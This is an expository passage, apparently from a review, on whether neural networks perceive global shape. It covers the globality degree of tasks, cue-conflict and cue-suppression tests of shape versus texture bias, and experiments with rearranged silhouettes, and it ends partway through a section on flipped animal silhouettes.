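The globality degree of a task is the smallest number of patches that together supply a set amount of information about the correct answer. If S is a set of patch positions, X(S) is what those patches contain, Y is the correct answer and α is the required amount, then the degree is the size of the smallest S for which

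I(X(S); Y) ≥ α

where I is the mutual information. With a threshold of 0.1 bits, the majority task has degree 1 and the parity task has degree 3. With a threshold of 0.4 bits the majority task has degree 2, and with a threshold of 1 bit both tasks have degree 3.

An answer can have a low degree and still depend on many patches. The majority depends on all three squares, but one square is enough for a better-than-even guess. Lotfi and colleagues tested whether the degree affects learning. Their images were grids in which a handwritten digit indicated one of the rows, and that row contained four small photographs of aeroplanes and cars. A vision transformer learned to classify whether the class of the first photograph was in the majority in that row, but neither it nor larger models learned to classify whether that class occurred an odd number of times.

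This difference is to be expected because a network in training has to find the informative patches, and the number of combinations to search grows quickly. Lotfi and colleagues expect learning difficulty to scale with nᵏ/α, where n is the number of patches and k is the globality degree. With 196 patches, going from degree 1 to degree 3 raises nᵏ from 196 to about 7.5 million. Abbe and colleagues conjecture more generally that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance only if the degree stays constant as the input grows. They proved, under certain technical assumptions, that learning fails for one version of a task with a growing degree.

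### Cycles, strings and mazes

Lotfi and colleagues returned to connectedness to get tasks with a high degree. In their cycles task, an even number of dots lie on an invisible circle, joined by straight lines into either one closed loop or two loops of half the size, and the network must classify which. Every dot has two lines in both cases, so counting the lines at each dot doesn't help, and the connections of fewer than half the dots give no information about the answer. The strings task replaces the lines with smooth curves and hides the dots. In the maze tasks, the network must determine whether a route connects a blue cell to a red one.

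Lotfi and colleagues then compared the cycles task with ImageNet by hiding random patches during both training and testing. They used a large vision transformer pretrained on image–text pairs. The model still classified ImageNet photographs well above chance with 90 percent of the patches hidden, but it could not learn the cycles task with 12 dots once 30 percent of the patches were hidden. They conclude that ImageNet is a local task and that the cycles task needs at least 70 percent of the patches on average.

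The first conclusion is well supported and agrees with the success of BagNets on ImageNet. The second is doubtful, because the experiment measures what the model learned, not how much information the visible patches contained. If a hidden patch interrupts a straight line, an ideal observer can often infer the missing piece from the visible parts on either side. Without prior training, the same type of model failed the task even when nothing was hidden and all the information was available. The experiment also hides patches at random, while the definition is based on the best few positions, fixed in advance for the whole dataset. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate locality with a patch that shows a cat's whiskers, but the position of the whiskers varies between photographs, so no single position is as informative as the example suggests.

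They also gave the two easier tasks to multimodal language models, which accept both images and text. This table gives the percentage of correct answers, without external tools, for models released in 2024 and early 2025. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles, 6 dots | 61.9 | 68.9 | 63.4 |
| Cycles, 8 dots | 51.6 | 55.4 | 54.7 |
| Cycles, 10 dots | 49.9 | 50.5 | 49.8 |
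| Maze, 4 by 4 cells | 50.6 | 55.3 | 52.4 |
| Maze, 6 by 6 cells | 48.4 | 49.4 | 51.2 |

The decline in the first three rows is what we would expect if globality were the obstacle. The maze results fit that explanation less well. A maze of 16 cells has few parts to combine, yet the models were already close to guessing, so they may have had trouble seeing where the walls were.

Tests from 2026 on related tasks support the same conclusion. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six newer models could follow a wire and list the coloured dots along it. Even though no wires crossed, Gemini3-Flash got 76.7 percent of the lists right, GPT-5.4 got 51.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 12.5 percent. Between 40 and 54 percent of the errors were jumps to a neighbouring wire.

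Their second test is more informative about globality. The models had to follow a spiral that kept the same length and the same eight dots as the number of turns increased and the gaps between them shrank. People's accuracy fell only from 100 to 98.6 percent, while GPT-5.4's fell from 94.7 to 20.3 percent and Gemini3-Flash's from 96.0 to 48.3 percent. The closer turns were easier to mistake for one another, which is a problem with a local step. The number of dots to put in order cannot explain the fall, because it never changed. In *TraversalBench* (2026), many models likewise followed long stretches of a path correctly and then went wrong at a crossing. Neither study repeats the cycles or maze tasks. Stronger models have also come out since the spring of 2026, when these results were obtained, so the results do not show what such models cannot do in principle.

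### One step or many

A person can solve a maze with a pencil without considering many parts at once. Minsky and Papert noticed that the properties that perceptrons fail on can also be computed this way. A program that goes through the pixels one by one can compute parity by remembering only its place and whether the count so far is odd or even. Another simple program can decide connectedness by keeping track of only two pixels at a time.

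Lotfi and colleagues similarly trained vision transformers to colour in a small part of the loop or maze, take the result as the next input, and repeat until they can answer. Each step has a low globality degree because it depends only on the edge of the coloured area. Networks that had to answer directly never rose above chance on the main tasks, even with 632 million parameters and a million training images, but networks that worked step by step learned all of them. After training on mazes with short routes, a step-by-step network was 99.8 percent accurate on mazes with long ones, compared with 54.4 percent for a network that drew the whole solution at once.

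The globality degree of a task therefore describes how hard the task is to solve in one step. A network can solve a task with a high degree through a series of local steps, so its success does not imply that it represents the whole figure.

### Parity with and without the histogram

Parity also exposes a problem in the definition. Suppose an image has n patches, each made entirely black or white by a coin toss, and the task is to decide whether the number of black patches is odd. The visual definition gives this task degree n, the highest possible, because seeing any n − 1 patches leaves odd and even equally likely.

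In the original definition for language, the observer also receives the histogram of the input, a list of how often each word or symbol occurs. For the image, the histogram would give the number of black patches, which shows whether that number is odd. The degree is then 0, the lowest possible. If the question concerns only k of the n patches, the degree with the histogram is the smaller of k and n − k, because the observer can either look at those k patches or count the black ones among the others and subtract that count from the total.

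Both versions are reasonable. A transformer has no built-in order for its inputs, so it should easily learn anything that depends only on counts, and Abbe and colleagues include the histogram for that reason. Lotfi and colleagues leave it out because patches of natural images are usually large and distinctive enough to fit together in only one way. The histogram would then determine the entire image, and every task would have degree 0. They acknowledge that the histogram should be included again for very small patches. But then the definition depends on patch size, and there is no exact boundary between small and large.

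The two versions also use "global" in different senses. With the histogram, nothing that a position-free count can capture is global, however many patches contribute to it. Without the histogram, only joint dependence matters, so a count can be as global as any other feature.

### Patch size and the choice of images

Even with the histogram settled, the degree depends on how one divides the image into patches, so two degrees are comparable only if the patches are the same. If each black or white square in the parity task is 16 pixels wide, an image 224 pixels wide has 196 squares. The degree is then 196 with patches the size of a square, 49 with patches 32 pixels wide, and 4 with patches 112 pixels wide. If a single patch covers the whole image, every task has a degree of 1, provided the image contains enough information to reach the threshold.

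The choice of images matters even more. Abbe and colleagues first asked a transformer whether two points were connected in graphs with 24 points and 24 randomly drawn links. It soon reached more than 80 percent accuracy, apparently because points with many links are more likely to be connected to others. In the cycle task every point has the same number of links, so the transformer can't use this clue. The question is the same in both datasets, but only the cycle dataset has a high globality degree.

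Navon's compound letters are a more awkward case. If the large letter could be any letter of the alphabet, anywhere in the image, one or two patches would not be enough to identify it. But if it is always an H or an S, and always in the same place, a single patch is enough, because the upper part of the H's right-hand upright is missing in the S. The large letter then has a degree of 1, although it is the standard example of a global figure in psychology.

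### Whether parity is global to the eye

Parity is as global as a property can be by both order and the visual version of the globality degree, but it is hard to see as global in any perceptual sense. Changing one square in a large random checkerboard from black to white flips the parity, but the picture looks the same. An odd number of squares does not form a figure at any hierarchical level. Parity is also not a configural property like closure, because it does not depend on how the squares are arranged. People can use parity in the even and odd textures, but there the rule applies to blocks of four pixels and has visible effects such as straight edges.

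Symmetry, by contrast, is easy for people to notice, and Gestalt psychologists counted it among the properties of wholes. Yet Minsky and Papert note that symmetry about an axis chosen in advance has order 2, because a perceptron only needs to compare each pixel with its reflection. Its globality degree is also low. Suppose squares are black or white at random, and in half of the images the right side mirrors the left. One square gives no information about whether the image is symmetrical, but a square and its reflection together give 0.31 bits, because a mismatch rules symmetry out. With a threshold of 0.3 bits, symmetry therefore has degree 2 however large the image is, while the degree of parity grows with every square added.

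## Measuring shape against texture: cue conflict and cue suppression

Order and globality degree describe tasks, but a network can often solve a task in several ways. To find out which evidence a trained network uses, researchers have mostly tested shape against texture. A cue-conflict test uses images like the cat with elephant skin, and the network's answer shows whether it follows the shape or the texture. In a cue-suppression test, experimenters degrade either the shape or the texture and measure how much accuracy the network loses. For ResNet-50, cue conflict suggested a strong preference for texture, while the best-known suppression test suggested a greater dependence on shape.

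### The cue-conflict experiment

In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues began by removing one visual cue at a time. They collected 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bicycle and oven, and turned them into black silhouettes and edge drawings. People recognised far more of these images than four convolutional networks did. But the networks had been trained only on photographs, so they may have failed because the images were unfamiliar rather than because texture was missing.

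The researchers therefore used style transfer to make images that contain both cues and look more like photographs. They took the texture from the Gram matrices of one picture and the shape from a network's responses to another. For animals, the texture pictures showed skin or fur. Few man-made objects have such a distinctive surface, so their texture pictures showed many objects of the same kind side by side, such as bottles. The researchers kept only source pictures that all four networks classified correctly.

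Five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of a shape with a texture made 1,280 images. In 80 of them, both cues came from the same category, so the analysis left these out. Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers translated the 1,000 ImageNet categories into the same 16. The result is a ratio:

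shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a network names the shape category in 20 of 100 images, the texture category in 60, and something else in the other 20, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25 percent. The experiment measured a shape bias of 95.9 percent for people, 42.9 for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16.

Two control experiments changed the instructions. People who were told to ignore the texture answered almost exactly as before. People who were told to ignore the shape and click on the texture category still chose the shape quite often. In a third control, the researchers filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. People still preferred shape, but the networks' bias toward texture was weaker.

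### Training and architecture

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that a convolutional network can learn to prefer shape. They used style transfer to render every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81 percent.

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Hermann, Chen and Kornblith looked for the cause of the networks' usual preference for texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the large letter or the small letters in Navon's compound figures, treating the large letter as shape and the small ones as texture. The same 26 letters appear at both levels, so the two tasks differ only in scale. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed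 fewer examples to learn the large letter.

The training images had a larger effect than the architecture. Standard training uses random crops as small as 8 percent of a photograph, and crops that small often cut off most of the object's outline. Training ResNet-50 on central crops instead raised its shape bias from 19.5 to 28.4 percent. Shape bias reached 62.2 percent with random crops of at least 64 percent, strong random colour changes, added blur and noise, and longer training, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6 to 71.1 percent. Another training recipe raised shape bias from 21.9 to 40.4 percent without reducing accuracy. By contrast, replacing every convolution with a local form of attention made almost no difference.

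A network with a low shape bias can still carry information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the responses of ResNet-50's last convolutional layers to cue-conflict images. It classified shape correctly for 66.2 percent of the images and texture for 80.9 percent. Much of the shape information was still present just before the end of the network, although the network's final classifications mostly followed texture.

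### Objections to the images and the icons

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Tom Burgert and his colleagues raise three objections to the cue-conflict experiment. First, the texture cue still contains colour and local shape. Second, style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, so a network that adds up evidence from all positions gets more evidence for the texture category than for the shape category. Third, the icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

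The filled silhouettes give the background objection some support, since the networks preferred texture less strongly when it stayed inside the object. But that control changed more than the background, because the texture also no longer flowed around the object's inner contours. The effect of the icons is unknown. People who were told to choose the texture still had to answer with the same silhouettes, and a silhouette of an elephant is a poor label for grey skin. Burgert and colleagues used written category names in their own experiment, but they did not show people cue-conflict images.

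In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Pum Jun Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name the shape category and the texture category of cue-conflict images. People named the shape correctly 78 percent of the time and the texture only 42 percent. They also agreed with one another more about shape than about texture. Their Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

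This makes the figure of 95.9 percent for people harder to interpret, since people may have given some of their shape answers because they did not recognise the texture. They had recognised nearly all of the original texture pictures, so style transfer must have made the textures harder to recognise. It sometimes makes the shape harder to recognise too. In one image, elephant skin covers a keyboard so thoroughly that the keyboard is hard to make out.

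Kim and colleagues also tested what kind of shape survives style transfer. Networks' accuracy on the shape cue in cue-conflict images varied across categories mainly in line with their accuracy on edge drawings. It did not consistently track their accuracy on silhouettes, as it should if the images preserved an object's shape as a whole. Accuracy on the texture cue was also correlated with accuracy on the pure shape images, which suggests that the texture cue also contains some shape information.

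Kim and colleagues treat silhouettes as a measure of global shape and edges as a measure of local shape. This division is slightly too simple, because a drawing of a cat's edges includes its outline as well as its eyes and whiskers. So the correlation doesn't prove that networks use only local contours, but it does show that a high shape bias is weak evidence that they use whole outlines.

### What the ratio leaves out

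A network that chooses the shape category for 8 percent of images and the texture category for 2 percent has a shape bias of 80 percent. A network that scores 80 and 20 percent has the same shape bias, although it recognises each cue ten times as often. *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations* describes the extreme case, in which a single correct shape answer and no correct texture answers give a shape bias of 100 percent.

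In tests by Hermann and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 named the shape category for 11.7 percent of images and the texture category for 48.4 percent. The remaining 40 percent of its answers matched neither category, so the shape-bias ratio excludes them. A rise in shape bias can therefore mean that a network recognises shapes better, or only that it recognises textures worse.

Kim and colleagues also object to restricting the possible answers. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second for a picture of a cat, and the test allows only "cat" and "dog", the network gets credit for recognizing a cat that it took for a rabbit. When they allowed all labels, the average accuracy of convolutional networks on cue-conflict images fell from 20 to 4 percent for shape and from 30 to 21 percent for texture. The objection hardly affects the main result for ResNet-50, whose shape bias was 22 percent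 with the restricted set and just under 20 percent with all labels.

### Testing each cue separately

Kim and colleagues instead propose REFINED-BIAS, a benchmark that uses separate images for shape and texture. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by surface, such as strawberries and cheetahs. To make a shape image, a program cuts the object out of a photograph, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. The texture images are the rearranged interior patches described earlier. People named 99 percent of the shape images and 87 percent of the texture images correctly.

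The benchmark also gives partial credit. It ranks a network's possible answers by score and takes 1 divided by the rank of the correct one. If the correct answers to three images rank first, second and tenth, the average is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53. Kim and colleagues call the average over the shape images "shape sensitivity" and the average over the texture images "texture sensitivity". Dividing shape sensitivity by the sum of the two gives a new measure of preference, but the two separate figures are more informative. The table compares them with the old measure.

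| Network | Shape bias under cue conflict | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, patches 9 pixels wide | 6.5% | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| BagNet, patches 33 pixels wide | 6.2% | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 22.2% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, trained on mixed and altered images | 19.8% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, trained against strong adversarial attacks | 73.8% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

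The last network's shape bias is almost at the human level, yet it is less sensitive to both shape and texture than the standard ResNet-50. The network trained on mixed and altered images recognises both cues much better than the standard one but has a slightly lower shape bias. These cases are good evidence that shape bias does not measure how well a network recognises shapes.

The near-equal figures for the standard ResNet-50 are less meaningful than they look, because they compare performance on drawings of hourglasses with performance on pieces of strawberry, and the two tasks may not be equally hard. Different categories could favour either shape or texture. When Kim and colleagues used categories with less distinctive shapes and textures, training methods designed to increase reliance on shape no longer reliably changed the preference score. White lines on black are also unfamiliar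 to networks trained on photographs, a problem that led Geirhos and colleagues to use style transfer. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by choosing categories that networks could still recognise.

The new measure also does not isolate global shape. Kim and colleagues define shape as geometric structure that does not repeat, and they deliberately include local details, such as those that distinguish an iPod from a comic book. The BagNet with 33-pixel patches never relates one patch to another, yet it scores 0.24 on the shape images, so some of the objects in them must be recognisable from short stretches of contour.

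Among the convolutional networks, those with wider receptive fields tended to have higher shape sensitivity (rank correlation 0.94). Kim and colleagues suggest that a wide field helps a network combine the parts of an object. But ResNet-152's receptive field is 1,451 pixels wide, more than six times the width of its input, so most of it lies outside the image. Networks with wider fields also tend to be deeper and more accurate, so the correlation doesn't show whether field width, depth or accuracy explains the higher shape sensitivity.

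### Smoothing surfaces and shuffling patches

Burgert and colleagues distinguish the cue a network prefers when cues conflict from the cue it relies on to recognise ordinary images. They measured reliance by degrading one kind of cue at a time in 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories. A ResNet-50 had classified most of these photographs with high confidence.

To suppress texture, Burgert and colleagues used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but, unlike ordinary blur, leaves strong edges fairly sharp. To suppress shape, they cut the image into a grid of patches and shuffled them. In an image 224 pixels wide, the patches are about 75 pixels wide in a 3 by 3 grid and about 37 in a 6 by 6 grid. They call the 3 by 3 shuffle a suppression of global shape and the 6 by 6 shuffle a suppression of local shape.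 To suppress colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people each saw only one version of a given photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and then chose a written category name or "not clear". The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that people and networks retained.

| Observer | Smoothed surfaces | Shuffled, 75-pixel patches | Shuffled, 37-pixel patches | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
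| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 89.2 | 87.0 | 24.0 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 92.1 | 93.0 | 63.6 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when surfaces were smoothed and almost three quarters when small patches were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Shuffling small patches reduced accuracy more than smoothing did in 88 percent of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The categories least dependent on local shape included corn, zebras and stone walls. Networks trained on aerial photographs, where the categories include fields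 and residential areas, depended more on texture.

The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, which again suggests that the difference between them comes from training. However, modern training often includes images with squares cut out or pasted in from other photographs, which may have taught the network to cope with square patches without changing which features it uses on intact photographs.

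Shuffling also adds straight edges along the cuts. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied only these edges onto unshuffled images. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54 percent on the images with added lines and 7 percent on the shuffled ones. The lines clearly lower the score a lot, but they do not explain the whole drop after shuffling. The ResNet-50 with modern training scored about the same with the lines (55 percent) but much higher after shuffling (34 percent), so its advantage on shuffled images does not come merely from tolerating lines.

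A more serious difficulty is that the two kinds of degradation may not be equally severe. Burgert and colleagues measured both using two texture scores, based on fine contrast, and two shape scores, based on the position of edges. The filter left about half of the texture score and 80 percent of the shape score, while the 6 by 6 shuffling left all of the texture score and only 18 percent of the shape score. Because the shuffling removes more of the shape than the filter removes of the texture, a larger drop in performance under shuffling does not show that the network relied more on shape.

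The texture score is also narrow, measuring only contrast within windows 11 pixels wide and the amount of fine detail in the whole image. Shuffling barely changes either, but it disrupts statistics that relate points 50 or 100 pixels apart. Gram matrices from deeper layers include features of that size. An image can therefore keep all its texture by this score while losing much of what Geirhos and colleagues counted as texture.

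### Matching the damage

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two kinds of damage on one scale. They point out that moving an image five pixels to the side greatly lowers the shape scores, because the edges no longer line up with the original, while the object stays just as recognisable. Such scores can confirm that a method changes edges, but they can't be used to measure how much useful evidence it removes.

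Their scale measures how well simple features still separate the categories. A program divides each image into regions and records the fine and coarse detail in each. It then finds the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories in the undamaged images. For any version of the images, J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage is

1 − J(degraded) / J(original)

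For example, if J falls from 4 to 1, the damage is 0.75. Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to suppress texture and smooth warping to suppress shape, and compared networks at strengths where the two methods did similar damage. All five convolutional networks they tested retained less accuracy under blur than under warping. By this test, the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

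The matching is sensible, but it may not have caused the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced both methods of degradation. Even without matching, at one typical strength of each new method, four of their five networks did worse under blur than under warping. ResNet-50 retained 64 percent of its accuracy under blur and 72 percent under warping. Gaussian blur weakens contours as well as surfaces, whereas the bilateral filter was chosen to preserve contours. Warping bends a cat's outline, but the ears stay on top of the head and the edges of the eyes stay unbroken. Shuffling breaks contours and separates neighbouring parts. A network that recognises cats by their eyes and ears could therefore still recognise them after warping but not after shuffling, in which case both results would be correct.

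The scale selects from up to 512 combined measurements using only 800 images, so some of the separation it finds is probably specific to those images. The scale could therefore register a harmless change as damage. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods, networks, images and features they used.

### Grating squares and dotted circles

A third position is that both tests, properly done, give the same answer. Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that convolutional networks are biased towards texture because of their architecture. On this view, small filters favour fine local patterns, pooling discards the spatial relations that make up a global shape, and more data or altered training images won't remove the bias.

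The supporting experiment uses images 28 pixels wide. In training, every square is filled with a grating and every circle with dots, at varying sizes and positions, so a network can tell the two classes apart by shape or by texture. The test set has four kinds of image: the familiar combinations, the reversed ones (a dotted square or a grating circle), texture covering the whole image, and shape with a neutral filling. The networks were almost perfect on the familiar combinations. On the reversed ones, which test cue conflict, their answers mostly followed the texture. Cue suppression gave a consistent result, as the networks did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

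This clearly shows that networks can rely on texture over shape even when shape would have worked equally well. The result is compatible with the Navon experiment by Hermann and colleagues but goes further. That experiment showed that networks can learn the larger figure when the training labels require it, but not which level they would use if both predicted the label.

The experiment does not show that the preference comes from convolution. Kayyam reports the advantage of texture alone for the whole group of networks, which included a vision transformer and a multilayer perceptron. A multilayer perceptron has no small filters or pooling, and every unit in its first layer receives every pixel. If such a network also does better with texture, the stimuli are a likelier cause, since dots and stripes may be easier to tell apart than squares and circles at this resolution. A convolutional network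 modified so that few of its units respond at once relied less on texture, but the improvement did not carry over to textured images of digits and clothes.

The shape in this experiment isn't clearly global either. One corner is enough to distinguish a square from a circle, and a corner fits into a patch a few pixels wide. A network's failure with the plain shapes is therefore weak evidence about whether it uses whole outlines, as success would have been.

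Kayyam replies to Burgert and colleagues that suppression leaves some of each cue behind, so a network may keep its accuracy by using leftover texture. This is fair for the smoothed images, which kept about half of their texture score, and Burgert and colleagues list incomplete suppression among their limitations. But leftover texture cannot explain the results on the shuffled images. Shuffling leaves fine surface patterns almost intact, so a network that relied on them should have done well. The standard ResNet-50 instead lost 72 percent of its accuracy. Kayyam would need to argue either that the artificial edges caused most of the loss or that the texture the network relied on consists of larger pieces.

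The evidence from training counts against the strong version of the claim about architecture. Changes in training alone raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 22 to 81 percent in one study and from 19.5 to 62 percent in another. Kayyam answers that such training changes the behaviour but not the mechanism, so the original bias returns under new conditions. That may be true, but the experiment with squares and circles can't test it because it used no altered training images. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte was more cautious in Quanta Magazine, saying that the architecture allows networks to combine local features into global patterns, but that this does not happen automatically when they train on standard images.

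### One behaviour under two names

The abstract of Kayyam's paper, *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, attributes most evidence for shape bias to "local fragments", and Burgert and colleagues say that networks rely on local shape. Both therefore accept that a standard network can do well using pieces of an object. They disagree partly about whether to call those pieces texture, so the titles "CNNs Don't See Shape" and "ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture" sound more opposed than the views are.

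One image in the cue-conflict test shows an aeroplane covered in clock faces. If a network answers "clock", Geirhos and colleagues count this as a texture answer, because a crowd of clocks has roughly the same statistics everywhere. They note that a single object within such a crowd can still have a local shape. Under Burgert and colleagues' definition, the rim and hands of each clock are also local shape. The same "clock" answer can therefore be described as texture bias or as reliance on local shape.

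The following table extends this to three imaginary networks that each use only one kind of evidence. The entries are what we would expect if suppression worked as intended.

| Evidence used | Answer under cue conflict | Loss from smoothing | Loss with 75-pixel patches | Loss with 37-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine surface pattern, a few pixels wide | texture | large | small | small |
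| Parts about 50 pixels wide, in any position | texture | small | moderate | large |
| Outline of the whole object | shape | small | large | large |

The standard ResNet-50 mostly gave texture answers and lost 20, 17 and 72 percent. The second row fits these results best. A network of the kind it describes is texture-biased in one test and relies on local shape in the other, and the two results are consistent. Reliance on local shape would also explain why VGG-16 did so well on texture-synthesised photographs, which scramble an object's parts but keep many of them whole.

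The match is only approximate, and ResNet-50 surely uses more than one kind of evidence. Elephant skin has no parts comparable to a clock face, so when the network classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, it is probably responding to something finer. It also does worse under both kinds of smoothing, which suggests that fine detail contributes. For zebras and corn, the first row may be more accurate.

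Kriegeskorte's remark that texture is shape at a fine scale removes much of the disagreement. If texture and shape differ only in size, which of the two a network uses depends on how large we say a piece must be to count as shape. One can instead measure how accuracy changes with the size of the intact pieces. For the standard ResNet-50, accuracy falls steeply somewhere between 75 and 37 pixels.

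Size is not the only difference between shape and texture. One clock face and a wall of identical clock faces contain the same contours at the same scale, but only the wall is a texture by the definition of Geirhos and colleagues, because the pattern repeats and the position of any one face doesn't matter. A cat's eyes may be as small as the clock faces, but their position relative to the nose matters a great deal for recognizing a cat's face. Features that are small are often also ones whose position doesn't matter, so an experiment has to vary these two properties separately.

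Coarse shuffling comes closest to doing so, since it moves patches 75 pixels wide without changing their contents. People lost 3.5 percent of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost 17 percent. People probably lost less because they can name a cat from one patch that contains its face, even if they would normally use the whole animal. Their small loss shows that they can do without the arrangement, not that they ignore it or rely on global shape less than the network does. A test of whether an observer uses the arrangement needs images in which rearranging the same patches changes the correct answer.

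## Rearranging the parts of an object

Researchers test whether a classifier uses the arrangement of an object's parts by keeping the parts and rearranging them. Early experiments turned the object into a jumble. Newer ones use patches that form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another, so a classifier that ignores the order must get one of the two wrong. Both concern configural properties, which depend on how parts are related.

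### Silhouettes cut into pieces

A silhouette has no surface texture, so a network that classifies one correctly is probably using its contour in some way. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested VGG-19 on 40 black silhouettes. The correct category was among the network's top five predictions for 20 of them. Some of the mistakes suggested that it was responding to short stretches of contour. One silhouette was a simplified bear with mostly straight edges, and the top predictions for it included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch".

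The researchers then took six silhouettes that the network classified correctly: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. They made two versions of each. For the first, they cut the object up and joined the pieces in a different order, which kept most of the contour but not the overall shape. For the second, they kept the overall shape and gave the contour a sawtooth edge. Ten people saw the rearranged versions and ten others saw the sawtooth versions. They all wrote down what they thought each object was.

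| Silhouette | VGG-19, correct answer in top five | People, one second | People, unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 of 6 | 97% | 95% |
| Pieces rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% | 37% |
| Sawtooth edge | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

The human results for intact silhouettes come from 24 other objects, shown in the same session as the rearranged ones. The network misclassified only one rearranged silhouette, the shirt, for which its labels included "sweatshirt". Its labels for the sawtooth silhouettes often included curly-haired dogs such as poodles.

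People and the network differed sharply, but the comparison covers only one network and six images, chosen because the network succeeded on the intact versions. The scoring also favoured the network, which could make five guesses while people wrote down one name. Some people may have recognised what the pieces came from but declined to call the result a hammer. All the participants remarked that the rearranged objects were not real examples of their categories, and one described the violin as "pieces of a broken guitar". The arrangement also affected the network, which on average gave the correct category 2.26 times as much probability when the silhouette was intact.

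The sawtooth edge is also a less neutral change than it seems, because it both removes the smooth contour and adds many small corners, which the network responds to as it would to curly fur. The failure shows that contour detail can override the overall shape, but the network may still have used the overall shape to some extent.

People did far better when Burgert and colleagues shuffled photographs. A patch of a photograph can show much more than a piece of a silhouette, which contains only a bit of outline. People therefore need the arrangement less when each piece contains more information.

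### Circles made of corners

A network might ignore overall shape only because its training never required the network to use it. Two years later, Baker, Lu and colleagues tested this with circles and squares in *Local features and global shape information in object classification*. They took AlexNet, already trained on photographs, and retrained it on 16,000 outline drawings to answer "circle" or "square". They retrained only the last layer's weights in one version of the experiment and all the weights in another. In both versions, the network misclassified fewer than 2 percent of new drawings.

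The researchers then tested the network on eight figures whose overall shape conflicted with their elements. Some were circles made of right-angled corners, and others were squares made of half-circles. The network classified only two of the eight by their overall shape, both small circles made of small corners. It classified every square made of half-circles as a circle.

They then retrained the network on circles and squares made of stars, clouds, squiggles or plain lines. Each kind of element appeared equally often in both shapes, so the element no longer indicated the shape. The network learned this task almost perfectly, and it now classified six of the eight conflicting figures by their overall shape. Without further tests, it would have seemed to have learned to use global shape.

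But when the researchers broke four of these figures into separate fragments, destroying the circle or square, the network gave the same answers with about the same confidence. It also classified a circle made of fewer, larger corners as a square, with 84.6 percent confidence. When they placed straight lines along circles and squares but turned each line at random, the network classified nearly everything as a circle. It got 1,350 of 1,369 circles right, but only 59 of 1,369 squares.

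Baker and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to rely on coarser filters, which blur a row of small corners into a smooth arc. An arc is only a piece of a circle, so this would be a larger local feature and not a relation among all the parts. The explanation fits the results with large corners well. The fragments are weaker evidence, because the network could only answer "circle" or "square", and a person with the same two options might also answer "circle" for the pieces of one.

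The researchers go too far when they conclude that global configuration plays no role in how such networks recognise objects, even after training designed to promote it. They point out themselves that their training images had another local clue. Neighbouring elements of a square always differed in direction by 0 or 90 degrees, while those of a circle differed by 12 to 60 degrees. A network could solve the task by comparing neighbours, so the training did not force it to use the whole figure.

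### Animals with one half flipped

In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception* (2022), Nicholas Baker and James Elder disturbed the arrangement more subtly. They cut animal silhouettes in half along a horizontal line, flipped one half from left to right, and rejoined the halves. The resulting "Frankenstein", as they called it, might have its head facing left and its feet pointing right. Almost every stretch of contour is unchanged. Published descriptions disagree about which half they flipped, but this hardly matters, because flipping the other half gives the mirror image of the same figure.

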